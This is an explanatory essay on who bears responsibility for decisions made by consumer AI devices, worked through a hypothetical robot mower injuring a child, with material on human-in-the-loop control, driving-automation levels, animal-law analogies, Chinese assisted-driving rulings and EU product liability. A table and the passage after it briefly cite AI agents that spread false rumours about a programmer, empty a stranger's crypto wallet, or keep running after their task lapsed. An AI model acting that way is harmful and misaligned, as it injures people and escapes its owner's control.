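# Who is responsible for what a consumer AI device decides, and whether a human must stay involved

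## What a device decides and what it means to be responsible for it

Many consumer products now contain software that chooses what the product does next. Cars steer and brake, insulin pumps adjust doses, robots move around kitchens and gardens, and phone assistants spend their users' money. A device decision is a choice among several possible actions that the device makes through its own processing, without a person selecting the action. Some device decisions injure people or cost them money, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who, if anyone, is responsible for the harm and whether a person ought to stay involved while the device works. Courts and legislatures have answered parts of both questions. Their answers are worth studying, but a law can be unfair, and a moral question can remain open after a court has ruled.

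In a hypothetical case, a woman buys a robot lawn mower that steers by camera. Its software classifies what is in the camera image as grass, edging or obstacles, and the mower drives, turns or stops accordingly. The manual advises her to keep people and pets off the lawn during mowing. While the mower is running, the neighbours' small child crawls through a gap in the hedge. The software classifies the child's outstretched arm as grass, the mower drives on, and the blades cut the child's hand badly. The mower, rather than a person, chose to drive on, in the minimal sense of "choose" that the definition requires.

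The case is realistic enough, judging by robot mower tests from Stiftung Warentest, the German consumer organisation. The Star (2018) reported one that used mock feet and fingers to simulate accidents with eight mowers. All eight recognised standing children, but two did not stop for crawling ones and rode over the dummy feet. In another test, described in Galaxus' *Robot lawnmowers flunk test by consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest*, every mower spared the child's foot but almost every one cut the child's arm. Galaxus' *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* also mentions camera-guided models that had trouble with narrow boundaries, and one that tended towards the neighbour's lawn. These results are for past models, and mowers now on sale may do better. The advice in the manual is realistic too, and *How we test robot lawn mowers*, from the British consumer organisation Which?,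 points out that owners cannot always guarantee an empty lawn.

### How much the person does

The mower in the story has three settings, and the injury can happen on any of them. On *ask*, it sends a request to the owner's phone before each run and stays in its dock until she taps yes. On *alert*, it runs on a schedule and sends her a message with a live picture and a stop button at the start of each run. On *alone*, it mows whenever the grass is long enough, whether or not she is home, and sends her nothing.

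*Ask* puts a human in the loop, so a person must approve or perform a step before the device acts. *Alert* puts a human on the loop, so the device acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Alone* is full automation, where nobody is expected to approve, watch or intervene.

These labels can mislead, because on *ask* the owner approves the run but not the many small choices within it, including the choice to drive on over the arm. She is no more in the loop for that choice than she would be on *alone*, unless she happens to be looking out of the window.

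Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a stricter test based on what difference the person's answer can make to the result. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source, and continue with the reply, so what it computes may depend on both the program and the source. In their model, the source is the human. A question to the human is a "real query" only if different replies lead to different sets of possible outputs, not counting the option of halting the machine with no output.

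That gives three setups. Trivial monitoring has no real query: the person can stop the machine or let it finish, and if it finishes, the output is the same whoever was monitoring. An endpoint action has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. Involved interaction has more than one real query, with no limit set beforehand, so the person and the machine pass the problem back and forth. Chiodo and colleagues use a car's route planner as an example. If it presents a single route for the driver to accept or reject, that is trivial monitoring. If it presents several and the driver picks one, that is an endpoint action. If the driver helps plan the journey from the start, including when to leave and how many stops to make, that is involved interaction.

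By this test, both *ask* and *alert* are trivial monitoring. The owner's yes doesn't change what the mower does next, and she can otherwise only prevent or end the run. For an endpoint action, the mower would have to let her choose between, for example, three mowing plans. For involved interaction, it would have to send her questions during the run, such as whether to go round something lying by the hedge, wait or carry on, and act on her replies.

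Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, though they accept that it can fail in more complicated ways and that frequent exchanges between person and machine make it harder to tell whose contribution produced the result. A buyer also can't simply tell from the screen which setup a product uses. Twenty yes-or-no questions before a run may be formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2^20 options (about a million), too many for anyone to read, even though they look like a conversation. A product could also collect answers and ignore them. Whether any setup amounts to meaningful human control is a separate question. Such control requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct trace back to a person who understands it.

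SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines levels of automation for cars, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automation on any road that a typical driver could manage). The person's role changes most across the middle levels.

- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches for hazards, supervises the system and takes over at once when necessary.
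- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the seat need not supervise but must be ready to respond when the system issues a request to take over.
- At Level 4 the system, still within set conditions, also deals with its own failures, if need be by bringing the car to a safe stop. The person is a passenger and may be asleep.

A Level 2 driver is on the loop and also does part of the driving. Level 4 is full automation within limits. Level 3 fits neither description well, because the person may stop watching but must stay available to take over.

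The manufacturer determines a feature's level and therefore the user's role, which matters for the moral question. The role does not depend on how the user behaves, so a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still the driver. SAE International describes the roles as technical rather than legal, and the whole scale as descriptive. Naming someone the supervisor in a manual does not by itself make it fair to blame that person when supervision fails.

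### What "responsible" can mean

In the causal sense, everything that helped cause the injury is responsible for it, including the blades, the software, the owner's tap on "yes" and the gap in the hedge. Causal responsibility alone does not justify criticizing anyone. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* describes someone who flicks a light switch that has a bomb secretly attached to it. She causes the explosion, but she could not reasonably have known that she would, so the outcome does not reflect the exercise of her agency.

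Moral responsibility requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes it, in general terms, as concerning voluntary actions whose morally significant outcomes make praise or blame appropriate. Legal responsibility is whatever a legal system's rules assign to a person, and someone can have either kind without the other. Under strict liability, a legal duty to pay for harm without proof of carelessness, a mower company that took every precaution might still owe the family money. A passer-by who watched the child crawl towards the blades and kept quiet may have broken no law in some countries, but most people would blame him.

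Responsibility can also concern either the past or the future. A person has backward-looking responsibility for something that has already happened when others may properly blame them for it, call on them to explain it or require them to repair it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy ties this sense of responsibility closely to praise, blame, punishment and desert. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something goes well in future. Before the accident, the owner had some duty to think about the gap in the hedge, and the manufacturer had some duty to test its software on children lying down as well as standing up. People are often blamed later for neglecting such duties. But someone can have a forward-looking duty without being to blame for what happened. Even if nobody could have foreseen the fault, the manufacturer would have a duty the next morning to correct the software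 in every other mower it had sold.

Suppose the child's parents now come to the owner's door. They might want to blame her, hear an explanation, or get money for the hospital bill, and what justifies one of these demands may not justify another. A guest who trips on a rug and breaks a lamp will often offer to pay for it, and nobody thinks the worse of the guest. Conversely, *Brute Luck and Responsibility* holds that being responsible for an outcome does not by itself create a duty to compensate anyone, and that a further argument is needed to establish one.

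The demand for an explanation is the least familiar of the three. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Kiener argued that a person can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. It is enough that the person caused the harm and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type. He takes from Bernard Williams the example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver was careful, so he does not deserve blame. Yet if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, he would show the parents disrespect and add a second harm to the first. He owes them an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. Answerability is this duty to give others an explanation and justification, whether or not one was at fault. Kiener distinguishes it from strict liability because proof of due care can free the driver from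 blame but makes no difference under strict liability.

Kiener opposes Shoemaker's account, which holds that people are answerable only for what reflects the quality of their judgment, so the unlucky driver is not answerable. Kiener calls his argument an inference to the best explanation, not a knockdown argument. A follower of Shoemaker could reply that the driver owes the parents compassion, and that compassion is enough. The two sides disagree about who has to answer when nobody was careless, but both can accept that asking a person for reasons is different from condemning them.

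Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, considers answerability from the perspective of people affected by an automated decision. They may reasonably ask why it was made, and it is up to the humans who use and develop the system to give reasons. A technical record can help those humans explain the decision but cannot replace their explanation. If the mower's log reads "grass, 94 per cent", the parents learn something about the software, but nobody has yet given them a reason for what happened.

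### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have long relied on two conditions for blame, which Coeckelbergh traces to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the action originate in the person, who must act voluntarily and with sufficient control. The knowledge condition requires that the person know what they are doing. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts three conditions because it lists a causal connection to the outcome and the freedom to choose separately.) Aristotle's list of what a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument they are using. Philosophers often overlook this item, as Coeckelbergh remarks, but it becomes important with machine learning.

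When the mower is set to *ask*, the owner meets both conditions fairly well, at least when the run begins. She decides whether the mower leaves its dock, and she can look at the lawn first. If she sees the child there and taps yes, almost anyone would blame her. If the child arrives twenty minutes later, her earlier approval didn't give her control over that moment or knowledge of it.

On *alert*, she can control the mower only by pressing the stop button, which helps only if she has time to press it. If the mower travels at half a metre a second and the child crawls out two metres ahead of it, she has four seconds to look at her phone, understand the picture and press the button. What she knows also depends on whether she is watching.

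On the *alone* setting, she has no control over the mower while it runs and may not know that it is running. Beforehand, though, she bought the mower, chose the setting, left the hedge as it was, and knew that small children lived next door. She therefore had control over the circumstances and knew of a risk, which may or may not be enough for blame. That is much less than controlling the blade and knowing that a child is there. On all three settings, she has no idea how the software tells an arm from grass.

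The manufacturer chose the camera, the training images and the tests, so the fewer decisions the owner makes, the more what the mower does depends on those choices. But the manufacturer's staff are far away when the mower runs, and they will never see this garden. They know that the mower will mistake some arms for grass, but not which ones. Coeckelbergh notes that even the developers of software that learns from examples may understand how it works in general but be unable to explain a particular output.

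How much this matters may depend on the kind of responsibility at issue. Many philosophers hold that nobody is responsible for what lies beyond their control. Van de Poel and Sand observe that this leaves open what type of control is needed, and whether it is the same for blame, accountability and forward-looking responsibility. Four seconds may be too little time to blame the owner for not pressing the stop button, but she had all spring to mend the hedge.

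### Who might be responsible, and how many at once

The buyer may be responsible, having chosen the mower, the setting and the hour. So may the manufacturer, which designed, tested and sold the product. Society may also be responsible, including the regulators who set safety standards, the legislators behind them, and a public that enjoys the convenience and tolerates the risk. Or perhaps nobody is to blame, and the case contains a responsibility gap, a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. The mower itself is not a candidate because it has neither free will nor awareness of what it does. Coeckelbergh shares this assumption with standard approaches to responsibility and does not argue for it.

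More than one party may be responsible. When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say who was responsible for what, which philosophers of technology call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed to the accidents, and investigators found it hard to blame any single person. The difficulty of tracing responsibility does not show that there was little of it.

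Blame is not a fixed quantity, so blaming one party does not necessarily leave less for the others. Suppose the manufacturer of the mower on *alert* saved money by never testing it on crawling children, and the owner saw the child on her phone screen in good time but did nothing. Her conduct is dreadful, but the manufacturer skipped the same tests for the same reason whatever she did, so her inaction can hardly make it less blameworthy. Cases in which neither failure would have caused harm without the other are harder. If the camera misread the arm only because the owner never cleaned the lens and the manufacturer never tested a dirty one, each contributed only part of the cause, and philosophers disagree about whether each is then less responsible than a sole culprit would be. Even then, their shares of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total.

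It is even easier for several people to be answerable for the same outcome. Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among the people who played a role in a fatal accident with a self-driving vehicle, and an explanation from one of them does not excuse the others from giving theirs. But if the child's treatment costs €40,000, the payments towards it should total €40,000 however many people were at fault, and whoever settles the claim has to divide that sum.

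## The case for holding the buyer responsible

The injured child's parents go first to the mower's owner, and they have several arguments for holding her responsible. The mower is her tool, and people are responsible for what they do with their tools. She benefited from using it and exposed the child to the risk. She knew the garden and could switch the mower off. Dog owners are already responsible for animals they cannot fully predict.

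### Tools, risks and local knowledge

On the simplest view, a robot mower is a complicated tool. It has no purposes of its own and cuts grass only because its owner wants short grass, so whatever it does while mowing, she does by means of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes a similar idea in criminal law, Gabriel Hallevy's "perpetrator-via-another" model, in which a person commits an offence through an innocent agent. A man who orders his dog to attack somebody is criminally liable for the attack, and an owner who steered her mower at the child would be liable in the same way.

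The security expert Bruce Schneier takes a related view of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. In a passage included in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, he argues that the law should treat them as agents of whoever deploys them. He worries mainly that companies could otherwise replace employees with software and then disown its mistakes. Similarly, a consumer who could disown any purchase her phone assistant made would be tempted to keep the bargains and return everything else.

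But a device decision is by definition one that no person selected. The man with the dog chose the attack, whereas the owner of the mower chose only to have her lawn mown. A defender of the tool argument can reply that people who use simpler tools don't select every effect either. Someone who burns leaves on a windy day doesn't choose where the sparks go, but he is still to blame if they set fire to the neighbour's shed. That seems right, but his fault lies in having lit a fire in a wind. The argument now depends mainly on the risk he took, and very little on the fact that he was using a tool.

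The owner also took a risk, and most of it fell on other people. She gets her lawn cut without giving up her Saturdays, while the child next door is exposed to the danger without any benefit, so it seems unfair to leave the child's family with the hospital bill. Some legal systems partly accept this reasoning. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) notes that civil-law countries, whose law rests mainly on written codes, hold keepers of animals and motor vehicles liable without fault. A draft revision of China's road traffic law, in an unofficial translation from Newly Possible, would make even a faultless motorist liable to a pedestrian for up to 10 per cent of what compulsory insurance leaves unpaid.

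This argument supports making the owner pay more than it supports blaming her, but it does not show that she alone should pay. The manufacturer benefits from the sale, and all the users of such mowers could share the cost. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) adds that strict liability requires the owner to have, or be able to have, control over the system, and that owners of AI systems may have too little control.

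Still, the owner had some control that nobody else had. She knew that a small child lived next door, when the child usually played outside, and where the hedge had a gap. She could have blocked the gap with a board for a few euros or switched the mower off on sunny afternoons, and the manufacturer could do neither. Users of other devices are in a similar position. Someone wearing an insulin pump knows that she is about to go for a run, and someone using a shopping assistant knows that her sister has already bought the concert tickets. Such knowledge makes the user responsible for hazards that come from the surroundings, but it helps little with hazards that come from the software, such as a camera system that mistakes arms for grass, because the manufacturer knows more about those than she does.

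### Dogs, foxes and wolves

A dog also acts without its owner choosing each action, but few people accept "I never told him to bite" as an excuse. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches law at Harvard, has built a proposal on this comparison with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the AI scientist Joshua Joseph. He explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that the proposal sorts AI systems into four classes by their dangerousness, which is how much harm they can do, and their domesticity, which is their relationship to a responsible party, or how far someone can control them.

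| Class | Danger | Responsible owner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An airline chatbot that offered a customer a discount the airline did not want to honour |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A military AI system |
| Fox | Low | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

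Weinstock wants to extend the rules for animals with owners to foxes and wolves. One of his suggestions is a digital collar, a standard record of who owns an agent and what it has permission to do. A bank's website could then block any agent without one.

Most home devices have an identifiable owner when they leave the shop, so they start out as Pomeranians or pit bulls. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably a Pomeranian, and a mower with exposed blades is closer to a pit bull. A phone assistant with a credit card may also be a pit bull, since Weinstock thinks access to money makes an agent much more dangerous. Devices can also lose their owners. Weinstock compares an agent that keeps running after its task has lapsed to a stray dog. A mower that still follows its schedule after the family has moved out would be a household example.

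However, the proposal doesn't show that the buyer is the owner who should be held responsible. The chatbot's owner is the airline, not the customer. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* names manufacturers as the party courts can hold liable for self-driving cars. The person holding a real dog's lead usually also trained the dog, or at least could have. But the mower's buyer sets its schedule, while the manufacturer determines what it treats as grass. The comparison does establish that unpredictability is no general excuse for whoever is in charge, but it leaves open how to divide responsibility between two parties who each control part of the machine.

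Animal law also depends on what the keeper knows. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which a keeper can be strictly liable for, say, a dog that he knows has attacked people. If an AI agent has never behaved dangerously before, its user may lack this knowledge and so escape liability. A mower's owner is less likely to know of a danger than a dog's keeper, who is usually among the first to hear that the dog has bitten someone. Thousands of mowers run the same software, and reports of their accidents go to the manufacturer. By the time this mower reaches the child, others with the same software may have injured several people without its owner hearing of it.

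Not every device calls for the strictest rule. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying strict liability to all AI harms, the way courts apply it to people who use dynamite or tame lions. The canine classes fit well with that caution because they allow different rules for a vacuum cleaner and a mower.

### When the buyer sets the priorities

The buyer's responsibility looks greater if she has told the device what to prioritize. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a hypothetical self-driving car with a control for crashes in which somebody will be hurt whatever the car does. The passenger would choose a moral approach, such as putting passengers first or counting everyone equally. The manufacturer would have to provide the choice and make sure that the car followed it. The paper calls the decision both a task and a burden for the user.

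Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should be able to adjust an autonomous vehicle's ethics settings. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* sets out three options: a personal setting that each user chooses, a mandatory setting that is the same for everyone, and no ethics setting at all. It takes the terms for the first two from Gogoll and Müller (2017).

The case for a mandatory setting can be explained as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose a setting that puts passengers first reduces the risk to the driver who chooses it by one unit, but adds three units of risk spread evenly across everyone else. Whatever other people do, each driver is one unit safer with that setting. But if everyone chooses it, each driver avoids one unit of risk and takes on three from the others, for a net increase of two. Even selfish drivers then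 have a reason to want a law that removes the choice.

Luo and Mei, in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, also want the government to set a single standard, though they expect public discussion to decide what it should contain. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) favours a hybrid of personal and mandatory settings. *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* objects to both kinds of setting, arguing that a car programmed to choose one human life over another is bound to cause serious moral damage.

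Whoever is right about cars, the knob helps to show when choosing a setting makes a device's decision partly the user's own. Suppose the mower has a slider with two settings. On *careful*, it stops unless its software identifies grass with at least 98 per cent confidence, and on *quick*, 90 per cent is enough. The owner chooses *quick* because the mower keeps stopping at dandelions. When the child's arm appears, the software classifies it as grass with 94 per cent confidence, and the mower drives on, though on *careful* it would have stopped. The owner chose the rule that produced this action, even though she didn't choose the action itself, so the decision was partly hers.

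The buyer is less responsible if the facts are slightly different. At 99 per cent confidence, the mower would have driven on under either setting, so her choice would have made no difference to the injury. If the screen said only "quick: finishes sooner", she had no reason to think she was risking a child's safety to save half an hour. An owner who never touches the slider is even less responsible for the setting, because the manufacturer chose the default. The manufacturer also decided to offer *quick*, and it remains responsible for that decision when a buyer selects the setting.

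### Drivers of supervised cars

The clearest examples of holding users responsible in practice involve cars with driver assistance. On 13 February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published Guiding Case 271, about a driver surnamed Wang. According to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026), Wang had been drinking when he switched on his car's assisted driving. He used an illegally installed device to bypass the system's monitoring, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near its destination, blocking the road, and passers-by found him and called the police. He received a month and fifteen days in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan (about $580) for dangerous driving.

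Wei (2026) reports the court's rule from the case in *辅助驾驶,车主不能免责!最高法首发指导性案例*, written for the *People's Daily*. Under that rule, a car's assistance system cannot replace the driver. A driver who activates it is still the person performing the driving task and is responsible for ensuring safety. Someone who activates it and uses a privately installed accessory to evade its monitoring is legally responsible as the driver, even when not in the driver's seat operating the car. Chinese courts at every level must refer to the main points of a guiding case when they decide similar cases (HKU Law, 2023).

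The rule is narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Xinhua wrote that drivers retain "full responsibility" for safe driving, and Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) referred to their "primary responsibility" until cars are fully autonomous. The rule that Wei reports contains neither phrase. It concerns criminal responsibility and does not settle whether a manufacturer could share the blame for a crash or who should compensate a victim. It also holds the driver responsible rather than the buyer, although the headline of Wei's article refers to car owners.

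Another case shows that a driver can be held responsible without being the buyer. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that a man named Pei borrowed a car belonging to a relative of his friend and took both hands off the wheel while trying to use its assistance feature. When the system detected no hands on the wheel, it slowed the car to a stop on the expressway, and a lorry hit it from behind. The police held Pei fully responsible.

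China's draft traffic law would distinguish assistance from automated driving. Cars using only assistance would stay under the ordinary rules, and the person in the car would be responsible as its driver. If a car broke a traffic rule while an automated-driving function was active, the manufacturer or importer would have to deal with the violation. Newly Possible's *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving* adds that the company would also have to prove any claim that the function was unrelated to the violation.

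The moral case for this position is strong, since someone who agrees to supervise a car should do so. But Wang is unusually easy to blame because he drank, defeated a safety check and went to sleep. His case is little help in judging a sober driver who keeps her hands on the wheel but whose attention drifts for three seconds. Whether people can reliably supervise such systems is a separate, empirical question.

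### What buyers cannot inspect or agree to

The mower's owner cannot read its software, and reading it would probably not help her. Kolt (2026), who applies the law and economics of agency to AI agents, identifies unequal information as one of the main problems. He also doubts that monitoring, a usual remedy when one person acts for another, will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Watching the mower cut an empty lawn a hundred times without trouble would also teach the owner almost nothing about how it responds to a crawling child.

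Updates make matters worse. Suppose that in April she lays a doll on the grass, and the mower stops in front of it. In June the manufacturer installs new software to reduce needless stops, and in July the accident happens. Her test was sensible, but the mower no longer runs the software she tested. She could refuse all updates, but then she would miss the ones that repair dangerous faults. If the manufacturer can change how the mower classifies an arm after the sale, it has kept control over that part of the mower's behaviour, and it is hard to see why the buyer should become responsible for it by buying the mower.

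The manufacturer may reply that she accepted the terms of use. But her consent was weak, because she most likely tapped "accept" on a long text that she had not read and could not change, after she had already unpacked a heavy machine. Even full consent would cover only her own risks. The wearer of an insulin pump who understands the dangers of a lower glucose target can accept them for herself, but the neighbours' child did not accept any risk. A contract may settle how the owner and the manufacturer split the bill, but it does not remove the claims of someone who was not a party to it.

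Blaming an owner for using a machine near small children without understanding it would be too strict as a general rule. Hardly anyone understands the brakes of their car or the thermostat in their boiler, and people reasonably rely on manufacturers and inspectors. That reliance stops being reasonable when it goes against a warning. If the manual advises an owner to keep people off the lawn, she can't assume that the camera will protect them.

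### Care in choice, setup and maintenance

Buyers cannot vouch for the software, but they still owe other people the care that is within their power. Before buying, they could have read the public consumer tests that found mowers riding over dummy feet, and a buyer with toddlers next door has more reason to look for such tests than one without close neighbours. Setting up the mower includes marking the boundary properly, closing gaps, choosing hours when children are unlikely to be about, and perhaps telling the neighbours. After that, the owner has to clean the lens, install safety updates and respond to recall notices. If the mower has already bumped into a cat twice, its owner should stop using it until she knows why.

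How much a buyer must do depends on how much harm the device can cause and what the manufacturer has told her. China's draft law would require makers and importers of automated cars to train owners, supply manuals and videos that ordinary people can follow, and not advertise the system for conditions it wasn't designed for. A buyer who ignores such clear instructions has little excuse. But if the advertisement showed a baby on a blanket beside the mower, the manufacturer is to blame for much of the buyer's carelessness.

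The neglected duty must also have contributed to the harm. Suppose the lens was dirty, but the software would have mistaken the child's arm for grass even through a clean one. The owner deserves some criticism for not cleaning the lens, but the dirt did not cause the child's injury.

### The mower at each setting

If Kiener is right about answerability, the owner owes the parents an explanation on all three settings. Whether she also deserves blame depends on what she did.

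When the device is set to *ask*, the buyer should look at the lawn before she taps yes. If she approves the run from the office without looking, and the child is already on the grass, she is to blame for the injury, though not necessarily alone. If she looked first and the child arrived later, her approval was not careless, though she may have been careless to leave the gap in the hedge.

On *alert*, she is seriously to blame if she ignored the child on her screen, but not if she fumbled with her phone in the few seconds she had. She may still be at fault for relying on a button she could use only if she watched her phone for the whole run, especially while the hedge was unrepaired.

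On the *alone* setting, nobody can fairly blame the buyer for failing to watch, because the manufacturer sold her a mower that needs no watching on that setting. But her setup duties are heaviest here, because nobody will be present to correct a mistake while the blades are moving. If she left a gap in the hedge and let the mower run on afternoons when the child played outside, she was careless, and the parents may blame her for that even though she never saw the run begin. If the hedge was sound in the evening and a storm tore the gap overnight, while she was away and could not have known, she did what a careful buyer could do, and the parents would have no good reason to blame her. She could also honestly tell them that she didn't know why the mower mistook an arm for grass.

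## The case for holding the manufacturer responsible

The manufacturer may not be able to explain the mower's mistake to the parents either, but it set the level of confidence the software had to reach before the mower drove on. It also made money from the sale, hears about accidents elsewhere and can change the software at any time.

### Design choices and foreseeable failures

The slider with the *careful* and *quick* settings shows how much a designer can decide with one number. Suppose that 94 per cent confidence means that the thing ahead is grass 94 times out of 100. If a needless stop counts as one unit of harm, and driving over something that isn't grass counts as C units, the expected harm is 0.06 × C from driving on and 0.94 from stopping. Driving on is therefore better only if C is below 0.94/0.06, or about 16. In general, a confidence threshold of p makes sense if the designer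 sets C at p/(1 − p). That makes C 49 for *careful*, which has a threshold of 98 per cent, and 9 for *quick*, which has a threshold of 90 per cent.

C is an average over everything on a lawn that isn't grass, mostly stones, toys and edging, and the confidence figures of real software can be badly wrong. Still, by choosing the thresholds, the manufacturer decided how many needless stops it would accept to prevent one injury, even if nobody there described the choice that way.

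The manufacturer can also foresee accidents better than an owner can. Suppose the software misses one crawling child in 10,000, the company has sold 200,000 mowers, and each mower meets a crawling child twice a summer. An owner then has a one in 5,000 chance of an accident that summer, and she might reasonably never think about it. The company should expect 40 accidents, though its staff can't know in which gardens they will happen.

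If each injury costs €40,000 to treat, the 40 injuries cost €1.6 million, or €8 per mower. A company can add €8 to its price much more easily than one family can find €40,000. It also earns money from every mower that creates the risk. But the argument from profit is weaker than the argument from control. Buyers benefit too, and they would pay most of the €8. A charity that gave the same mowers away would also have just as much reason to test how they behave around crawling children.

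### Updates and the cost of prevention

The maker of a connected mower can fix a software fault on every machine overnight, whereas a company that sold a petrol mower in 1985 could do little about a fault discovered later except write to its customers. If the maker leaves the software unchanged after a third report of a cut hand, it is making a new decision, with much better information than it had when it sold the mower.

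Economists who study law often ask who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, uses this idea in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, which places liability mainly on developers because that costs society least. This is plausible for faults in the mower's vision system. If 200,000 owners each watched 30 one-hour runs, they would spend six million hours a summer making up for a fault that a few engineers might correct once. But it is plainly wrong for the gap in the hedge, so the argument supports the same division of hazards between manufacturer and owner as the earlier argument about the owner's local knowledge.

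### Hilbert's five layers

"The manufacturer" may be several companies, and the people in each do different things. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, sorts their choices into layers and grades responsibility at each layer by what people there intended and could foresee. He begins by distinguishing conventional programs, which follow steps a programmer wrote, from learning systems, which work out their own steps from examples and a goal. Somebody has to set that goal before learning can begin. The software's mistake of treating this arm as grass came out of a process in which people decided what it should get better at, even though nobody wrote that rule.

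Applied to the mower, with some invented details, the five layers look like this:

- **Objective.** Developers, and the investors behind them, choose what training rewards or penalises. If the mower's developers made mistaking an arm for grass no costlier than mistaking a dandelion for an obstacle, they gave the software little reason to be careful about arms. Hilbert's own example is an American healthcare algorithm whose designers used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, which skewed access to care against Black patients.
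- **Training.** The developer selects data and corrects the system's behaviour. Here the picture library might contain thousands of standing children and almost none lying down.
- **Deployment.** The company that puts the system into use chooses the audience, the safeguards and the warnings. The mower company sells to families, offers *quick* and describes it as "finishes sooner".
- **User interaction.** The user gives the particular instruction. The owner selects *quick* and a sunny afternoon.
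- **Continuing care.** After the product is in use, people have to watch for signs of failure and act on them. The owner should stop using a mower that has bumped into a cat.

Hilbert calls responsibility at the first two layers structural because it concerns what the system is generally disposed to do. He calls it contextual at the deployment layer and instrumental at the last two. At every layer, he asks whether the choice was the party's own conduct, whether it caused the harm, whether harm of this kind was foreseeable, and what share the party should therefore bear. Where nobody can separate the contributions, he would use joint and several liability, which lets the victim claim the whole sum from any of the parties.

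Hilbert compares a learning system to a die to explain how someone can be responsible for an output that nobody chose. The maker of a one-sided die knows how it will land. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the odds but not any particular throw, and remains responsible for that choice. On this account, a chatbot is a die with an astronomical number of sides, weighted by its developers' choices. The mower's software is a die with fewer sides. Its makers chose a process that would classify some arms as grass, though they didn't choose that result for this arm.

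Hilbert thinks a clear warning about a rare bad throw might move responsibility from the die's maker to the person who rolls it. That is true only if the person can act on the warning. "Keep children off the lawn" is useful advice to an owner with a fenced garden. But if the warning is "The camera may occasionally fail to recognise limbs", she can do little except stop using the mower, and the warning doesn't protect a neighbour's child who never read it.

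The framework works well for identifying people whom a company might prefer to leave out, such as whoever set the penalties. It is less clear about who is responsible for the last layer, continuing care. Hilbert's table of the layers assigns it to users and operators, but elsewhere in the article he expects companies to monitor their systems as well. With a mower, the company should carry most of this duty because it receives the accident reports.

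Tracing a device's decision to a developer's intention also doesn't show that the developer was at fault. Hilbert, who discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits about social media and AI, says that the chain of human intention behind today's systems never breaks. Even if that is true, a developer could have set a heavy penalty for missed limbs, collected plenty of pictures of crawling children and tested the result well. All of these choices would be intentional, but none would be wrong. Hilbert can reply that he also grades responsibility by foreseeability, but then courts would decide most of the difficult cases by foreseeability and use intention mainly to identify whom to question. He also offers no formula for dividing responsibility, so courts would have to use judgment, as they already do when several people are at fault.

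### The European rule for defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate anyone the product injures, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives a moral reason in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. It says that liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technological production fairly. The recitals also treat software as a product, whether it runs on the device or in the cloud, and its developer as a manufacturer. The company that trained the mower's vision software could therefore be liable alongside the company whose brand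 is on the mower.

The victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court looks at all the circumstances, including the instructions, how the company presented the product, reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. The mower company would point to its manual. The parents would answer that small children wander, that gardens have gaps, and that the company sold the mower to families. Their case would be good but not certain. Under the Directive, a better camera on a later model would not be enough on its own to establish a defect.

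Proving a defect inside trained software is difficult, so the Directive helps the victim in several ways. Once the parents present a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if

- the company fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

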